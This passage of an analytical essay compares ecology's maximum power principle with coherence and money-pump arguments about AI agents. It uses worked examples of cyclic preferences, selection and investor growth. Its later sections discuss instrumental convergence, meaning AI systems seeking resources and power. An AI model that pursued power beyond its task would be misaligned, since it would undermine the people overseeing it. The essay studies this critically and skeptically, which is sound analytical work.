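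Selection might still close the gaps for a different reason. Suppose Ana and Ben get two offers, one worth 3 to Ana and −1 to Ben, the other worth 3 to Ben and −1 to Ana. If each vetoes the offer they dislike, both get nothing. If they agree to accept both offers, each gains 2. Couples who can strike such bargains will do better than couples who can't, and a couple who always did so would act much like a single agent maximizing the sum of their utilities. But the couple who veto have only missed a gain. Unlike a money-pump argument, an argument from missed gains has to show that rivals can get those gains and that the bargain will hold.

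### Would anyone exploit the weakness?

Bales doubts that AI systems would avoid exploitation. As Harris summarizes his argument, an agent gains nothing from protection against trades that nobody will offer. Even a perfectly coherent agent is also exposed to ordinary exploitation, just as a perfectly coherent investor can lose everything to someone who knows more about the stock market. Avoiding all possible money pumps is also computationally intractable, so the effort might be better spent elsewhere.

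He points to companies, which face fierce competition but often let their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors are choosing between a factory, a ship and a laboratory.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Factory | Ship | Laboratory |
| Second | Ship | Laboratory | Factory |
| Third | Laboratory | Factory | Ship |

Suppose a board of three directors prefers, by two votes to one each time, the factory to the ship, the ship to the laboratory, and the laboratory to the factory. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's are cyclic, like those of the agent in the money pump. Companies with such boards survive, presumably because hardly anyone can charge them for trading around the cycle. The example shows that an exploitable system can survive in a competitive environment, but not that the same weakness would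 be harmless to a program that trades with strangers thousands of times a second.

Bales also argues that avoiding exploitation wouldn't guarantee expected utility maximization, because an agent can break the continuity condition without accepting a sure loss. Such an agent might pay 1 unit for any chance, however small, of something it considers infinitely valuable, and it would probably, but not certainly, lose the money. He allows that AI systems may approximately avoid exploitation where they are likely to meet it, including when dealing with people. His view is close to Grace's, but he puts more weight on the drawbacks.

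### The two arguments premise by premise

The comparison in this table is drawn here and comes from neither literature.

| Question | Maximum power principle | Coherence arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What do the survivors maximize? | Useful power, in watts | A utility function that the argument leaves open |
| What eliminates the failures? | Rivals that take the energy they leave | Exploiters, or surroundings that make going in circles costly |
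| What does selection act on? | Organisms and, more doubtfully, whole ecosystems | Agents with preferences, or the designs behind them |
| What if nobody exploits the weakness? | A slower, more efficient system can do better | An incoherent agent loses nothing |
| What threatens to empty the claim? | Adding constraints afterwards | Choosing the utility function afterwards |

Useful power is a physical quantity, and a researcher who has settled what counts as useful can measure it before a competition starts. We have to infer utility from an agent's choices, so we can use it to make predictions only if we infer it from some choices and test it on others. If a rat picks sugar water over plain water and plain water over salt water, we can predict that it will pick sugar water over salt water, and that prediction could be wrong.

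In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth asks in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximates a utility maximizer and a rock doesn't. Some utility functions would make the claim trivially true of both. He thinks the coherence theorems can help, because they tie particular utilities and beliefs to the trade-offs that a system accepts. He compares this to option prices, from which traders can work out the market's implied probability for each future price of a share. Similarly, we could infer something about a bacterium's utilities and beliefs from how much safety it gives up to swim towards sugar, but we couldn't do this for a rock, because it doesn't make trade-offs.

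The two arguments also differ in how failures are eliminated. When two batteries drew on a shared store, the fast one beat the slow one without using any information about it. A money pump requires someone to discover the agent's preferences, own the right goods and offer them in the right order. Competition for energy is common in nature, but exploiters of cyclic preferences are probably rare.

Cyclic preferences can be harmful even when nobody exploits them, as with Yudkowsky's traveller, who loses money on taxi fares. Suppose an animal takes in 100 units of energy a day and has cyclic preferences between three feeding sites. If each walk from one site to the next uses 5 units and the animal completes the circle once a day, it has 85 units left, while an animal that stayed at one site would have all 100 and so more energy for offspring. In this case, the incoherence reduces the animal's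 useful power, and both arguments imply that selection will remove such preferences.

Grace's three routes to coherence have only partial counterparts in ecology. An agent that notices it is wasting money can change its own preferences, but a forest can't notice that its power is low and correct it. Engineers can redesign an AI system much as farmers replace a crop. Only the third route, competition, is natural selection in the usual sense, and it works only if agents that lose money also leave fewer copies or have less influence. Both arguments also face the problem that selection among the parts may not benefit the whole. The board was incoherent even though each director was consistent, and the culture of fast bacteria had low useful power even though each cell had high power.

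Neither argument can assume that selection finds the best possible design. Wentworth expects it to find optima that are broad, meaning that most small mutations do little harm, and robust, meaning that they survive small changes in the environment. Selection cannot reach a very good design surrounded by bad ones, because it would eliminate every step towards it. This applies to leaves as well as decision rules, and is another reason to expect both power and coherence to fall short of their maximum.

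Low power and incoherence have different consequences when nobody exploits them. A slow battery with a private store does more total work than a fast one, so its low power is an advantage when it has no rival. An agent with cyclic preferences is safe when nobody offers it the cycle of trades, but it gains nothing from being incoherent unless coherence takes time or computing power that it could use for something else. Bales thinks it often does. If so, an absence of exploiters would favour some incoherence too, because consistency wouldn't be worth the effort.

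Both claims can also become empty, but it is easier to explain away a failure by choosing a new utility function than by choosing new constraints. An experiment can check whether a meadow is short of phosphorus, but saying that an agent wanted to hold C at noon only redescribes what it did, unless one also predicts what it will do at noon tomorrow.

A decision theorist should restrict in advance what the utility function can depend on, much as the ecologist lists constraints. An agent that gets money-pumped has clearly made a mistake if its utility can depend only on what it holds at the end, but no behaviour counts as a mistake if its utility can depend on the whole history of what it held and when. Grace's appeal to the agent's internal preferences also restricts the utility function, but it requires identifying those preferences independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain.

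### Does selection for power produce coherent agents?

The two arguments seem to fit together. If selection favours useful power, and incoherent agents waste energy, then competition for energy should produce coherent agents. The animal walking between feeding sites seems to be an example.

But most of the systems to which Odum applied his principle don't choose between options. A forest can have the highest net photosynthesis on its mountain without preferring anything. If its tendency to grow one way rather than another counted as a preference, so would a rock's tendency to roll downhill.

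Even if we treat what happens in an ecosystem as its choices, they don't have to be consistent for its power to be high. Suppose three grasses grow in a meadow, and the first crowds out the second, the second crowds out the third, and the third crowds out the first. The grasses would keep replacing one another in a cycle. If all three capture sunlight equally well and grow quickly into each other's space, the meadow's useful power could stay high throughout. Nobody takes energy from the meadow at each replacement, the way a trader could take money from an agent with circular preferences at each trade.

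Selection for power implies coherence only with several added premises. The system must make choices, and inconsistent choices must lose it more useful power than it would use to make them consistent. More consistent variants must also arise and pass the trait on. Some animals may well meet these conditions for some choices, such as where to feed. Those animals would then be coherent about food, but might not be coherent about anything else.

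### Do coherent agents seek resources?

The opposite inference, that a coherent agent will try to gain power, is more common in writing about AI. "Power" in this literature usually means the ability to bring about what one wants, rather than energy per second. A person who can veto a decision may have a great deal of this kind of power while using very little energy.

Coherence alone doesn't lead an agent to maximize energy flow or to survive competition. An agent could consistently prefer outcomes in which it used less energy, and nobody could run a money pump on it. It would still disappear quickly in a competition for energy.

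The usual argument adds that money, energy and influence are useful for many different goals, so agents with different goals will seek them. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. According to *Some existing selection theorems*, Alexander Turner proved that, under certain assumptions about the environment, the best strategies for most goals involve similar, power-seeking actions. Wentworth notes that these results aren't selection theorems. They concern what would be optimal for a given goal, not which agents will exist. Whether a result holds for "most goals" also depends on how one counts goals, much as the share of animals that looked unusual depended on whether ecologists drew survival rates or lifespans at random.

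*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the idea with a formal model and finds that it contains some truth but may not have much predictive value, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. Suppose an agent can have either a ladder, which would let it reach an orchard, or a boat, which would let it reach an island. Which gives it more power depends on whether it wants apples or shells. Having both is at least as good as having one, if carrying both is no burden. The paper finds that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense because an agent that controls the orchard, the island and nearly everything else can satisfy almost any goal.

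Selection could favour agents that accumulate resources, but this would be selection on what they want, and might depend little on whether their preferences are coherent. Suppose three investors each start with 100 units and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests everything. The second does the same but has cyclic preferences, and loses 3% of her wealth each year to a money pump. The third has coherent preferences and gives half of her earnings to charity. The second investor's wealth still grows faster than the third's, at about 7% a year compared with 5%.

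| Investor | Growth per year | Wealth after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent saver | 10% | 11,739 |
| Saver with cyclic preferences | 7% | 2,946 |
| Coherent donor | 5% | 1,147 |

The incoherent saver ends up with more than twice as much as the coherent donor. The donor isn't making a mistake, because she wanted the charity to have the money. If wealth determined which investors other people copied, donors would become rare sooner than investors with cyclic preferences. The coherence argument predicts only that the coherent saver will outgrow the incoherent one.

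*The Selfish Machine* separates these two routes to power-seeking. It begins with an argument it attributes to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, that AI systems won't have humanlike drives for dominance because the systems didn't evolve by natural selection. One reply is that instrumental convergence would apply to a system however it came about. The other is that selection could act on AI systems too. To assess the first reply, we'd have to know what goals a system has and what it could gain by pursuing them. To assess the second, we'd have to know whether systems that acquire more resources are copied more often, and whether the copies inherit the tendency to acquire them.
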